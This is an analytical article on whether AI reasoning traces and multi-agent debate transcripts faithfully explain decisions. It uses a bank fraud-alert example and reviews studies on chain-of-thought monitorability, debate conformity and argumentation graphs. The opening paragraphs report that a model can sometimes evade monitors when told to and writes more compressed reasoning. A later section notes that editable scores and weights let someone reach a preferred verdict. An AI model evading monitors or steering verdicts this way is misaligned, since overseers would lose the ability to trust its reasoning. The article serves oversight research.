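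The gap did not close on a set of health questions called *Patient Opinion*, where the added information shifted Astra's answers but its reasoning contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". However, Astra's final answers to those questions cited the added information more often than Sol's did, so an examiner should read the public answer as well as the private reasoning.

Astra can also do more than Sol without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured how long a mathematics problem could be, presumably in human working time, for a model to solve it half the time without written reasoning. The limit was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol. The institute cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. If the increase is even partly real, Astra may no longer need written reasoning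 for tasks that required it of Sol, and examiners would have to retest which tasks require it for every new model. The institute could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more phrases of unclear meaning.

OpenAI also reports that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when testers instruct it to, and thinks this risk may be largely limited to tasks that don't require written reasoning. The company still judges Astra better aligned than Sol overall, but that judgment is about how the model behaves. It doesn't let an examiner conclude any more from the absence of a reason in Astra's text.

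A looped transformer passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can take more steps before it has to write anything. This weakens the argument from necessity. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses this technique. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all.

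### Raw reasoning, a summary, or nothing

All this assumes that the inspector has the reasoning. If the bank runs an open model such as DeepSeek-R1 itself, it can save every token. With a hosted model, it can save only what the provider releases. This limits researchers as well. The Beam report uses GLM-5.3-Flash for comparison partly because that model exposes its full chain of thought.

Official testers don't always get full access either. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to examine a near-final version of Astra and could see its reasoning on two of them. It had no access to Sol's reasoning, so it used the older GPT-5.5 instead when comparing how often the models wrote about being tested. Ordinary users are meant to receive summaries of Astra's reasoning, but the UK institute found that these were often missing, up to 80% of them in long simulated cybersecurity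 tasks.

An inspector who reads a summary has to consider whether it accurately reflects B's reasoning, as well as whether that reasoning included what influenced B. Suppose B names the majority as a reason in 60% of influenced decisions, and the summary keeps that reason 70% of the time. The reason would then appear in only 42% of the summaries of influenced decisions. If it also wrongly appears in 5% of the summaries of uninfluenced decisions, a summary without it lowers the inspector's estimate that the majority influenced B from 50% to 38%, compared with 30% for the full text.

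A summary can also change the meaning of a reason it keeps. B might write, "the other two want to act, so I'll go along with them". If the summary reads "weighed the other agents' arguments", it implies that B considered their arguments, when B wrote only that it would go along with them.

The second question is much easier to test than the first because it only requires comparing two texts. A provider could let an independent examiner compare a sample of summaries with the originals in private. For individual decisions, the record should at least distinguish a missing summary from a call in which the model wrote no reasoning, since both would otherwise appear as an empty field.

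Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether to release the full reasoning text to everyone, because a developer whose users can read it may come under pressure to train the model to produce reasoning that looks safe. Customers and inspectors would then have more text to read but learn less from it. Confidential access for examiners should create less of that pressure, though the bank's customer would have to rely on the examiner's word.

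### Claims about agent B

The table assumes that the text is authentic, which the inspector can't establish by reading it.

| Claim | What the inspector has | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| B considered the changed phone number | reasoning that discusses it with correct details | supported | the model must have processed the information to write about it accurately |
| The majority influenced B | private reasoning that gives this as the reason | supported | fairly strong if false reports of this kind are rare; reruns with different recommendations can confirm it |
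| The phone number decided B's answer | a public argument that says so | weakly supported | a model may cite a respectable reason whether or not it mattered |
| The previous reviewer's line played no part | full reasoning that never mentions it | weakly supported | models often leave such influences out, and B had no need to write about this one |
| B did not trace the payment through a dozen accounts | full reasoning with no trace of it | supported, if tests show that this model can't do so silently | the work would have required writing; a newer model might not need to |
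| B's reasoning never mentioned the majority | a summary that omits it | unsupported, unless someone has tested the summaries | the summary may have dropped it |
| B wrote no reasoning | an empty field in the record | unsupported | the provider may have withheld the text or failed to deliver a summary |
| Nothing influenced B except the reasons it lists | any reasoning text | unsupported | no text reports everything the model computed |
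| Escalating was the right decision | convincing reasoning | unsupported | someone has to check the argument against the facts and the bank's rules |

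## Whether the exchanged arguments determine the group's verdict

The group's verdict depends partly on how the procedure combines the agents' answers, and that step may ignore their reasons. So even if every agent in the bank's debate reported its reasons accurately, the inspector would not yet know why the group escalated the alert.

A transcript is faithful to a group's decision if changing its arguments would change the verdict in the way the transcript implies. Suppose the judge writes that the new phone number outweighed the customer's earlier transfer abroad. Removing the point about the phone number from the arguments should then make "escalate" less likely, while removing a point that the judge dismissed should make little difference. For a message $m$ and an edited version $m'$, the effect on the verdict is

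$$\Delta = P(\text{escalate} \mid m') - P(\text{escalate} \mid m)$$

The exchanged arguments can fail to determine the group's verdict even when each agent's own text is faithful. A vote counts only answers, so an argument matters only if it changes an agent's answer. In a debate where the last speaker's answer stands, the verdict may depend on which agent happened to speak last. The bank's judge reads the alert file as well as the arguments, so it might have escalated based on the file alone.

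Conversely, Khan and colleagues had debaters argue for assigned answers, regardless of which answers the debaters would have chosen themselves, and the arguments made the judges much more accurate.

### Seven judges and one round of debate

In the single-author preprint *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) measured how much of a panel's agreement comes from its arguments. Seven models from seven companies judged whether 600 short programs were correct. Shu determined the correct verdicts by running each program against a full set of tests. The models first decided alone. In each of three further rounds, every model saw the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and decided again.

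On the 291 programs where every judge gave a readable verdict in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of debate and to 99.3% after three. Accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%, or two more programs judged correctly.

The wrong verdicts became harder to spot. Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and 16 of those were split votes that might have prompted someone to check. After three rounds, it was wrong on 22, all of them unanimous. Shu also tried replacing one judge's vote with the result of a partial test run, which corrected two verdicts before the debate but changed none after it.

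On a larger set of 323 programs, judges changed 276 verdicts in the first round of debate. Excluding six cases where the judge saw a tie, 96.3% of the changes were towards the majority of the other judges. One judge that had correctly found a bug changed its verdict, writing "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". But the 96.3% figure doesn't by itself show that judges copied the majority, because the majority was usually right and a judge that noticed its own mistake would usually have moved the same way.

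Shu therefore reran the first round under other conditions, and 280 programs had readable verdicts in all of them. (The last two percentages in the table follow from the shares that Shu reports.)

| What each judge saw before deciding again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first verdicts) | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% |
| No other verdicts, only a request for a second careful look | 83.6% |
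| The others' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% |
| The others' real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% |

Asking the judges to reconsider, without showing them anyone else's view, produced 79.6% of the rise in unanimity that full debate produced. Showing them the other judges' real verdicts without reasons produced 91.5% of it. Adding excerpts of the reasons raised unanimity by another 4.3 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.7 to 8.1. Persuasion may not explain all of that increase, because the excerpts also made the prompts longer and changed their format. Someone who read only the transcript would see judges disagree, read each other's arguments and then agree, and would probably greatly overestimate the effect of the arguments.

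The condition with random verdicts is harder to interpret. Shu found that 89.5% of changes in this condition followed the random majority, and concludes that judges follow random verdicts in either direction. However, each random verdict had a 0.82 probability of reading "correct", to match the judges' real verdicts, so about 99% of the majorities shown, excluding ties, would have read "correct". A judge that became more lenient on a second look would also have moved towards them. Checking how often judges who saw no other verdicts still moved towards the majority could separate the two explanations.

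The study lost more than half of its programs, and closely contested ones were more likely to be lost. Shu dropped a program as soon as one judge's reply contained no readable verdict, which removed 277 in the first round of debate. The judges had initially split four to three on 31.1% of these, compared with 3.7% of the programs that remained. One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses. With that judge excluded, unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round, on 298 programs. Arguments may matter more on the contested programs that dropped out, and longer arguments might persuade better than 400-character ones. A smaller test on 141 mathematics problems showed a similar rise in unanimity, from 73.8% to 97.2%.

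For the bank, the disagreement in calls 1 to 3 is probably a better sign of how doubtful the alert was than the later agreement between agents B and C.

### Disagreement that changes no answers

A heated transcript can mislead readers as much as a harmonious one. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), committees of two or three models discussed 50 opinion questions on political and social issues. At each turn, the speaker was prompted to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Speakers reported strong agreement with the argument they were answering in 71–96% of friendly replies, but only 10–19% of hostile ones. A separate model rated the replies without seeing these reports and mostly gave the same ratings, so the disagreement was visible in the text.

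Yet the members ended with the option they started with in 92–97% of comparisons, and much of the apparent conflict came from the tone instruction. An inspector therefore can't use the amount of dispute in a transcript to estimate how much the discussion mattered. Qian's results don't show that the models ignored good arguments, because keeping an opinion isn't a mistake on questions with no right answer.

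Shu's judges also kept about 88% of their verdicts in the first round of debate. Unanimity could still rise so sharply because nearly all the split panels had only one or two dissenters.

### Voting against debate

Changing a verdict is different from improving it. Choi and colleagues have a mathematical model in which debate, on average, adds nothing to a vote. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, set it out alongside a rival theory. In Choi and colleagues' model, each agent keeps a weight for every possible answer and adds one to a weight whenever another agent gives that answer. Let $\alpha_{i,t-1}$ be agent $i$'s weights before round $t$, and $p_{i,t}$ the share of its weight on the right answer after that round. If the agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it hears from, then

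$$\mathbb{E}[p_{i,t} \mid \alpha_{i,t-1}] = p_{i,t-1}$$

Suppose an agent has a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It hears from five others who hold the same belief. On average, three of them give the right answer and two give the wrong one, so the weights become 9 and 6 and the belief stays at 0.6. In one run, all five might give the right answer, raising the belief to 11/15, or 0.73. In another, only one might, lowering it to 7/15, or 0.47. A debate can therefore reverse the verdict in a single run without making the right verdict any more likely on average.

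The agents in this model respond only to how many others gave each answer. The model therefore describes what happens if reasons don't matter, but it can't show that this assumption is true.

The rival theory, by Hu and others, gives the content of a message a role. An agent considers several possible explanations $\theta$ of the case $x$ and asks how likely each message $z_j$ would be under each of them:

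$$P(\theta \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_n) \propto P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta) \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta)$$

Say that fraud and an innocent payment look equally likely from the alert file. Two agents write messages that are each twice as likely if the payment is innocent as if it is fraudulent. The third agent's message contains a more specific observation and is ten times as likely if the payment is fraudulent. The combined odds are 10 to 4 in favour of fraud, although the agents would have voted two to one for innocent. Under this theory, debate can beat voting if at least one agent starts with a message that fits the truth better than any alternative.

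The multiplication assumes that the messages are independent once the explanation is fixed. Copies of one model often make the same mistake, and three repetitions of it would wrongly count as three pieces of evidence. Yoa and colleagues consider the two theories compatible because they describe different conditions, so experiments are needed to determine which conditions hold in a given debate.

### Evidence that the reasons can matter

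Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, tested whether a model responds to the content of an argument. They used saved debates in which at least one agent had answered correctly and another incorrectly. They kept the question, the model's own first answer and the candidate answers fixed, and changed only the message from another agent. In one version, they removed every stated answer from the messages and matched correct and incorrect reasoning in length.

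Both small models tested gave the right answer higher odds after receiving messages with correct reasoning than after receiving messages with incorrect reasoning, on both sets of questions. The odds were about 7 times as high in the weakest case and about 240 times as high in the strongest. The models could not have been counting votes, because the messages contained none.

The benefit to a whole debate was much smaller. Zhao and colleagues applied the same finishing step, a vote followed by a judge, to the answers saved from each round. Accuracy was 76.5% on the agents' first answers and 78.5% after three rounds, so the exchange added about two points. They say this doesn't make debate generally better than voting. On one set of mathematics problems, all four groups built from the weaker model ended with lower accuracy than their initial vote.

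They also derive what such an average consists of. Let $H$ be the share of cases in which somebody has the right answer but the vote misses it, $N$ the share in which nobody has it, and $V$ the share in which the vote is right. If debate gets fractions $R$ and $I$ of the first two groups right and spoils a fraction $L$ of the third, its gain over voting is

$$G = HR + NI - VL$$

Suppose a vote among the models is right on 80 of 100 alerts, a minority of the models has the right answer on 12, and none has it on the other 8. If debate corrects 6 of the 12 and none of the 8, but makes 4 of the 80 wrong, accuracy rises by two points. Debate has then changed ten verdicts, and the average gain doesn't help the customers whose 4 verdicts went from right to wrong.

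These findings are consistent with Shu's results. Models can respond to good reasoning when an experiment isolates it, even though most of the agreement in an ordinary debate has other causes.

### The last speaker

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave one of three agents a false passage about the question. None of the agents was adversarial. Depending on the model and the task, the others adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24–62% of cases when it spoke last and in 0–17% when it spoke first.

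Some of these debates ended by "consensus", which in this software means the last speaker's answer in the final turn. A verdict recorded as the group's consensus may therefore be one agent's opinion. When one agent was misinformed, a vote was 6 to 13 points more accurate than this rule on the moral questions for all three models, and on the commonsense questions for one of them. Most of the difference came from debates in which the misinformed agent spoke last.

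In Xu and colleagues' debates, the stronger model's answer won more often when that model spoke first, so the last position is not always the one that helps. Becker and colleagues kept the same order in every turn, so their results don't show whether rotating the speakers would help. In the bank's debate, the inspector can shuffle the order in which the software lists the arguments and rerun the judge's call. If the verdict changes with the shuffle, something other than the arguments is affecting it.

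Becker and colleagues also compared debate with a vote among three agents that answered separately, with the same number having read the false passage. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. The group resisted the false passage mainly because the misinformed agents were outnumbered. In debates among five agents, only 10–36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. When two or all three agents had read the false passage, debate often did better than the vote, by up to 24 points.

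### Facts that disappear during discussion

An argument can't influence the verdict if the agents stop mentioning it before the deciding step. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) split moral dilemmas and news stories into single facts and marked those that could change a reader's judgment. They divided the facts among agents with opposing initial views and tracked which facts the agents still mentioned after each of three rounds.

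Between 22% and 72% of the important facts had disappeared from all the agents' texts by the end of the exchange. GPT-4.1 lost 67.8% of them on news stories, but only 19.2% when it wrote three rounds without reading anyone else's messages, so most of the loss came from the exchange. The facts that survived tended to be more abstract. Telling agents to be stubborn kept them from agreeing but hardly helped them keep the facts.

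Omissions may have affected some judgments. Wan and colleagues selected moral cases that a single model judged correctly when given all the facts, and the group judged 19.2% of them wrongly. In 59–76% of cases, the group's final majority matched the answer that the underlying model gave when asked directly. Wan and colleagues interpret this as a pull towards the model's prior view. However, random answers to yes-or-no questions would match about half the time, and the group and the single model could also agree because the facts favour one side.

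The exact percentages depend on which facts a language model identified as still present in each text. The bank's judge reads all six arguments, including the opening ones, so unlike a judge that reads only the last round, it can still use a fact that the agents later dropped.

### The standard the judge applies

The same arguments can lead to different verdicts under different judges. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, built a system in which a judge model scores each challenge and each reply for logic and for ethics. With weights $w_L$ and $w_E$ that add up to 1, the total score of each side is

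$$\sigma = w_L\,\sigma_L + w_E\,\sigma_E$$

A side wins if its total is higher by at least a set threshold. Otherwise the point stays unresolved.

Suppose the bank used this system with a threshold of 0.1. The argument for freezing the account scores 0.8 for logic and 0.4 for ethics, because a freeze would be hard on an innocent customer. The argument against scores 0.5 for logic and 0.8 for ethics. Freezing wins by 0.3 if only logic counts and loses by 0.4 if only ethics counts. With equal weights, the scores average 0.60 for freezing and 0.65 against, and neither side wins because the gap is below the threshold.

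Giovannelli and Kent ran ten debates per judge setting on whether free will exists, between an empiricist and a supernaturalist agent. The empiricist came out ahead when the judge scored logic alone or both logic and ethics. The supernaturalist came out ahead when the judge scored ethics alone, although its arguments were similar to those it made in the other settings. The experiment covered only one topic and one model, o4-mini. The agents also revised their positions after each ruling, so the arguments were not identical across settings. The bank could run a cleaner test by giving the judge the same six arguments with different instructions.

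An ordinary judge prompt, such as "decide which recommendation is best supported", leaves these weights unstated. Writing them down helps an inspector, but Giovannelli and Kent warn that setting a weight to zero doesn't remove the values a model acquired in training. An explanation of the verdict is therefore incomplete without the judge's instructions, even if it quotes every argument.

### Deleting a message and rerunning the rest

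To find out what influenced a particular debate, an examiner can use counterfactual replay. *Introspecter*, a tool that its developers presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, lets researchers change an agent's state in the middle of a debate and simulate everything that follows. For the bank's debate, the inspector could test agent C's opening argument like this:

1. Restore the record up to the end of call 3.
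2. Edit or delete C's message.
3. Rerun calls 4 to 7 many times.
4. Rerun the same calls equally often with C's original message.
5. Compare how often the two versions end in "escalate".

Step 4 is needed because the single verdict already in the record doesn't show how often the unedited debate would escalate. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for diagnosing failures of single tool-using agents, calls this comparison a placebo. It replays the agent's own action at the same step, lets the agent continue with fresh samples, and subtracts the result from the changed action's result.

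Suppose the inspector ran each version 100 times, with these invented results:

| What the later calls received | Debate escalates |
|---|---|
| All opening messages unchanged | 82 of 100 |
| C's message without the phone number | 79 of 100 |
| C's recommendation without any reasons | 78 of 100 |
| C's message deleted | 51 of 100 |
| Judge alone, with only the alert file | 55 of 100 |

Deleting C's message lowers the escalation rate by 31 points, with a margin of error of about 12, so the message mattered. Removing only its reasons has no clear effect, since the difference is 4 points and the margin is about 11. The other agents and the judge apparently responded to C's wish to escalate rather than to its reasons. If the transcript attributes the verdict to C's reasoning, it is unfaithful to the group's decision, even if that reasoning perfectly explains why C wanted to escalate. In the last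 row, the judge alone escalates far less often, so the debate did affect the verdict.

A single rerun could easily have led the inspector to the opposite conclusion. The unedited debate fails to escalate in 18% of runs, so a rerun after an irrelevant edit would fail to escalate just as often, and the inspector might blame the edit. Deleting C's message does affect the verdict, but a single rerun without it would still escalate about half the time, and the message would seem unimportant. Small effects take many runs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the escalation rate from 80% to 70%, the inspector needs about 290 reruns of each version, or 2,320 model calls for one edit.

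Running the models deterministically removes the random draws, but rewording C's message without changing its meaning could still have the same effect as the edit. The comparison runs should therefore include several such rewordings.

Deleting one message can also understate the arguments' combined effect, since A's opening argument may make the same point. Removing the phone number everywhere, as in the test of agent B, would avoid this problem, but it would test whether the fact mattered rather than whether anyone's argument about it did.

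## Computing the verdict from the displayed arguments

To find out whether agent C's argument mattered, the inspector had to rerun the bank's debate hundreds of times, because a language model made the final decision. The bank could replace that model with a formula. Language models would still write and score the arguments, but the formula would turn the scores into a verdict. The same scores would always give the same verdict, and anyone could calculate how much each argument contributed.

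Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, built a system of this kind to decide whether claims are true. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those. The model then scores each argument from 0% to 100% for how compelling it is. The system uses a formula to compute the claim's strength from these scores and accepts the claim if the result is above 0.5.

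### The graph and the formula

The arguments form a graph called a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, which has four parts:

$$\langle \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{R}^-, \mathcal{R}^+, \tau \rangle$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of arguments, including the claim itself. $\mathcal{R}^-$ lists which arguments attack which others, and $\mathcal{R}^+$ lists which support which. The function $\tau$ gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before taking its attackers and supporters into account. In Freedman and colleagues' system, the graph is a tree with the claim at the root, so every other argument attacks or supports exactly one argument.

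The formula, called DF-QuAD, starts with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports and works towards the claim. It combines the strengths $v_1, \dots, v_n$ of an argument's attackers into one number, and does the same for its supporters:

$$\mathcal{F}(v_1, \dots, v_n) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - v_i)$$

If there are none, the number is 0. With $v_a$ for the combined attackers, $v_s$ for the combined supporters and $v_0$ for the base score, the argument's final strength is

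$$\sigma = \begin{cases} v_0 - v_0\,(v_a - v_s) & \text{if } v_a \ge v_s \\ v_0 + (1 - v_0)(v_s - v_a) & \text{if } v_s > v_a \end{cases}$$

Suppose the claim is "the bank should freeze this account", with a neutral base score of 0.5. The supporter says that someone changed the phone number an hour before the payment, and the model scores it 0.85. The attacker says that the customer sent a similar sum abroad last year, and gets 0.70. The claim's strength is

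$$0.5 + 0.5 \times (0.85 - 0.70) = 0.575$$

so the bank freezes the account. In a rerun the model scores the same supporter 0.65. The attacker is now stronger, and the result is

$$0.5 - 0.5 \times (0.70 - 0.65) = 0.475$$

so the bank doesn't freeze it. The formula was exact both times, but the model's score had moved.

When a neutral claim has one supporter and one attacker, the verdict depends only on which has the higher score. A tie leaves the claim at exactly 0.5, which counts as a rejection. The wording of the claim therefore matters, because a tie would reject either "freeze the account" or "leave the account open", whichever was the claim.

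To recompute a verdict, an inspector needs every base score, including the claim's. In one of Freedman and colleagues' illustrations, about whether Spain once banned Kepler's works, the supporter and attacker also score 0.85 and 0.70, but the claim's final score is 0.75. The formula gives that result only if the claim's base score was about 0.71, and the illustration doesn't show that score.

The formula also treats each argument as a separate consideration. Five supporters with a score of 0.4 combine to

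$$1 - 0.6^5 \approx 0.92$$

which outweighs a single attacker at 0.9. If the five are paraphrases of one weak point, the model has won the argument by repeating itself.

### Accuracy against ordinary prompting

Freedman and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. They also ran the larger GPT-4o on the medical claims. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for the two OpenAI models, with one supporter and one attacker per claim.

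| Claims and model | Direct question | Chain of thought | Confidence score alone | Graph, claim starts at 0.5 | Graph, model scores the claim too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions, GPT-4o mini | 78 | 79 | 79 | 74 | 81 |
| Multi-step reasoning, GPT-4o mini | 77 | 75 | 74 | 66 | 74 |
| Medical, GPT-4o mini | 74 | 72 | 71 | 62 | 71 |
| Medical, GPT-4o | 85 | 85 | 82 | 74 | 83 |

An ordinary prompt had the highest accuracy in 16 of the 22 combinations of model and dataset, and one of the four graph variants did in the other six. Freedman and colleagues call the performance comparable, which is fair for the variants in which the model also scores the claim. Accuracy is usually lower when the claim's score starts at 0.5 and only the arguments can change it.

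That difference is a problem for the design because the claim's own base score is the model's direct opinion of the claim, and no displayed argument explains it. For GPT-4o mini, the graph with this score is about as accurate as the confidence score alone, so the arguments may add little.

A high base score can even make the arguments irrelevant. If the claim starts at 0.9 and has a supporter at 0.6, an attacker with the maximum score of 1 only lowers it to

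$$0.9 - 0.9 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.54$$

and the system still accepts it. A bank that wants the displayed arguments to decide should start every claim at 0.5 and accept the loss of accuracy. (The models in the table are old by the standards of late 2026, and the loss may be different for current ones.)

### Several experts and one deleted link

In the system above, a single model generates the arguments on both sides. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of graph for a discussion among several agents.

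1. Each of three experts, which are copies of one model with different roles, proposes an answer without seeing the others' answers.
2. All the experts write arguments for or against each proposed answer.
3. They review each other's arguments and support or attack them.
4. The author of an attacked argument can reply, and the reply counts as an attack on the attack.
5. A coordinating model marks every argument for relevance, evidence and logic. The average of the three marks is the base score.
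6. The formula computes the strength of each answer, and the strongest answer wins.

Software also drops arguments whose wording is too similar to that of arguments already in the graph, which reduces the problem of paraphrases. The bank's case would have up to three trees, one each for dismissing, investigating and escalating the alert.

To measure what an argument $x$ contributed to an answer $m$, ARGORA deletes the link from $x$ to the argument it addresses and computes the strength again:

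$$\Delta(x; m) = \sigma(m) - \sigma^{\ominus x}(m)$$

Here $\sigma^{\ominus x}(m)$ is the strength without the link. In the first version of the bank example, the claim's strength was 0.575. Deleting the attacker raises it to 0.925, so the attacker's effect was −0.35. Deleting the supporter lowers it to 0.15, so the supporter's effect was +0.425. Without the point about the phone number, the bank would not have frozen the account.

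Recomputing the verdict after an edit takes a fraction of a second and has no sampling error, whereas testing an edit to a free-text debate can take thousands of model calls. But recomputing doesn't show how the debate would have gone without a deleted attack, because it keeps all other base scores fixed and an expert who had never read the attack might have written different arguments. Deleting one argument can also understate the effect of its point if another argument repeats it. If a claim at 0.5 has two supporters at 0.8 that make the same point, deleting either one lowers its strength only from 0.98 to 0.90, although deleting both lowers it to 0.50.

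ARGORA also looks for single links whose deletion would change the winning answer. Jin and colleagues give an example in which an answer starts at 0.55, rises to 0.71 through its supporters, and beats a rival that ends at 0.69. They call such a win fragile. If no single deletion changes the winner, they take this as evidence that the decision is robust. But the winner could still change if the coordinating model scored the same arguments again.

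Using GPT-4o mini at temperature zero, Jin and colleagues compared ARGORA with four simpler methods: two kinds of prompt, each used once or with a vote over three answers. ARGORA beat the best of these methods on four of seven benchmarks, tied on one and did slightly worse on two. It gained most on questions about common misconceptions, scoring 88.2% against 82.6% for the best simpler method. The other three gains were between 1.6 and 3.2 percentage points, on sets of 250 to 500 questions.

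The comparison gives ARGORA an advantage because Jin and colleagues matched the number of votes to the number of experts, not the number of model calls. Three experts with three different answers make up to 21 calls before any rebuttals or argument scoring. When the experts disagreed, the graph usually corrected more answers than it made wrong. On one benchmark, which involves assigning people to teams, the strongest wrong answer was on average stronger than the strongest correct one.

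### A judge that can overrule the graph

ARGORA weakens the link between graph and verdict by also using the coordinating model as a judge. The model reads the proposed answers and a shortened transcript, but not the graph or its scores, and gives each answer a confidence score. The software then converts each set of scores, the graph's and the judge's, into shares that add up to 100%.

Suppose the graph gives "escalate" 40% and "investigate" 37%, while the judge gives "investigate" 55%. The judge's figure for "investigate" is 15 points higher than the graph's figure for "escalate". If that gap exceeds a set threshold, the software looks for a link whose deletion would make "investigate" win in the graph too. It might find that "escalate" loses when the phone number argument's link is deleted. If the deletion brings the graph close enough to the judge's assessment to justify changing the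 graph, the verdict becomes "investigate".

Recomputing the edited graph would give "investigate" every time. But the software removed the argument about the phone number because doing so produced the judge's answer, not because anyone found a fault in the argument. The explanation for the verdict is therefore the judge's opinion, which comes from an ordinary model call with all the problems described in earlier sections. The judge is also not very independent, since the same model assigned the base scores.

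With DF-QuAD, the override hardly changed the accuracy. It produced one fewer correct answer on one benchmark, two more on another and one more on a third, a net gain of two in 2,454 questions. A bank that wants an auditable verdict could therefore switch the override off with almost no loss of accuracy. If the bank leaves it on, ARGORA's automatic report records whether an override took place, and an inspector should treat each overridden verdict as decided by the judge.

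### Where the explanation stops

Freedman and colleagues argue that the graph is a faithful explanation because the arguments and the formula determine the decision. This is true of the step from the graph to the verdict, as long as no judge intervenes. An inspector can verify that step with a calculator, and no free-text debate allows a comparable check.

It isn't true of the path from the model to the graph. Suppose the bank includes the alert file in the scoring prompt, and the file still contains the line "previous reviewer: escalate". The model scores the argument about the phone number 0.85 with the line and 0.65 without it. The line would then have determined whether the customer's card worked, but both graphs would show only the phone number and last year's transfer. Saying that the supporter outscored the attacker would be accurate, but it would omit the line that made the difference.

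The arguments aren't a report of what convinced the model either. The system instructs the model to write one argument for each side and lets it decline only if it finds no convincing argument. A model that has already settled on an answer could write a weak argument for the other side or score its own side generously, and nothing in the formula would reveal this.

The design leaves less room for hidden influences than having a judge read a whole debate. Freedman and colleagues' scoring prompt gives the model only one argument and the statement it addresses. The bank could also leave the alert file out of the scoring prompt, or include only the facts from it that the argument cites. The inspector could test for remaining influences by changing one detail at a time, as with agent B.

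### How stable the scores are

The change from 0.85 to 0.65 in the example would be unrealistic if elicited scores varied by only 0.01 between runs. No one seems to have published measurements of this variation. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, compared four ways of obtaining the scores but ran each experiment only once.

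In their results, accuracy depended on how they obtained the score from the model. They either asked for it directly or used one of three sampling methods, which derived it from how much ten generated responses agreed. On the multi-step reasoning claims, with Gemma 2 and a neutral claim, direct scoring gave 65.6% correct verdicts and the sampling methods gave between 46% and 53%. Direct scoring was the best method in 25 of 36 settings and was not significantly worse than the best in the other 11.

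Zhou and colleagues used the same 500 claims per dataset as Freedman and colleagues, two of the same models, and nearly the same prompts. Their accuracies for direct scoring differ by at most about three percentage points. This suggests that average performance is fairly stable, but individual verdicts could still have changed in both directions.

The wording of the scoring prompt also affects the scores, so a score is hard to interpret without the prompt. Jin and colleagues found that models tended to give extreme scores, or scores between 0.8 and 1 whatever the quality of the argument. They therefore told the model to treat 0.5 as the score of an adequate argument and to expect most scores to fall between 0.30 and 0.70.

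Small variations matter when the two sides' scores are close. As an invented example, suppose the supporter's score varies around 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the attacker's stays at 0.70. If the variation follows a bell curve, the supporter scores below the attacker in about 31% of runs. Averaging nine independent scores would reduce this to about 7%. The bank should keep all nine scores, because a single score would not show the spread, even if it could be reproduced exactly.

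### Contesting a score

Supporters of the design reply that a wrong score is at least visible, so a person can challenge it. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the system wrongly rejects a claim because the model gave a fallacious attacking argument a score of 0.9. A user lowers the score to 0.5, and the verdict becomes correct.

They also prove that, under DF-QuAD, raising the base score of an argument on the claim's side never makes the claim weaker, and raising the score of one on the other side never makes it stronger. The same holds for adding arguments. The change may have no effect, for instance if the claim's strength is already 1. A free-text debate gives a customer no such guarantee, because adding a good objection to the prompt could change the verdict in either direction.

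The bank's customer could therefore object that 0.85 is too high for the argument about the phone number because she had reported a lost phone that morning. Or she could add that fact as an attack on the argument. If the attack scores 0.6, the supporting argument falls from 0.85 to 0.34, the claim falls to 0.32, and the bank unfreezes the account.

This is a good reply to the complaint that nobody can challenge a model's decision, but it doesn't make the score a faithful report. The customer can see the 0.85 but not what caused it. The right score is also unclear. Freedman and colleagues say that rating an argument's strength is quite subjective and that human ratings would probably vary widely. Without a standard for scores, the bank could reject her challenge as easily as accept it.

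Anyone who can edit the scores or weights can choose the verdict. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) gives each link a weight between 0 and 1 and describes a method that adjusts the weights until a claim reaches a desired strength. In the bank's graph, lowering the supporter's weight from 1 to 0.8 changes the verdict, because the supporter's contribution drops from 0.85 to 0.68, just below the attacker's 0.70. The researchers tested the method only on artificial graphs and intended it for users who disagree with a result. A bank could also use it to find the smallest change that justifies a verdict it already wants. The record should therefore keep the original scores and weights and show who changed them, when and why.

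### Fixing the graph before the case

Scores are harder to manipulate and easier to check if they are set before anyone knows whose case they will decide. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) proposes ArgEval, a system that sets scores in advance, and tests it on treatment recommendations for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

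A language model reads clinical guidelines and builds one general graph for each treatment, with arguments, base scores and conditions. For example, one argument against surgery applies only if the tumour involves a critical brain structure or the patient scores below 50 on a scale of everyday functioning. For each patient, a model extracts facts such as age and tumour location from the case description. Ordinary software then removes the arguments whose conditions aren't met, and DF-QuAD computes a score for each treatment.

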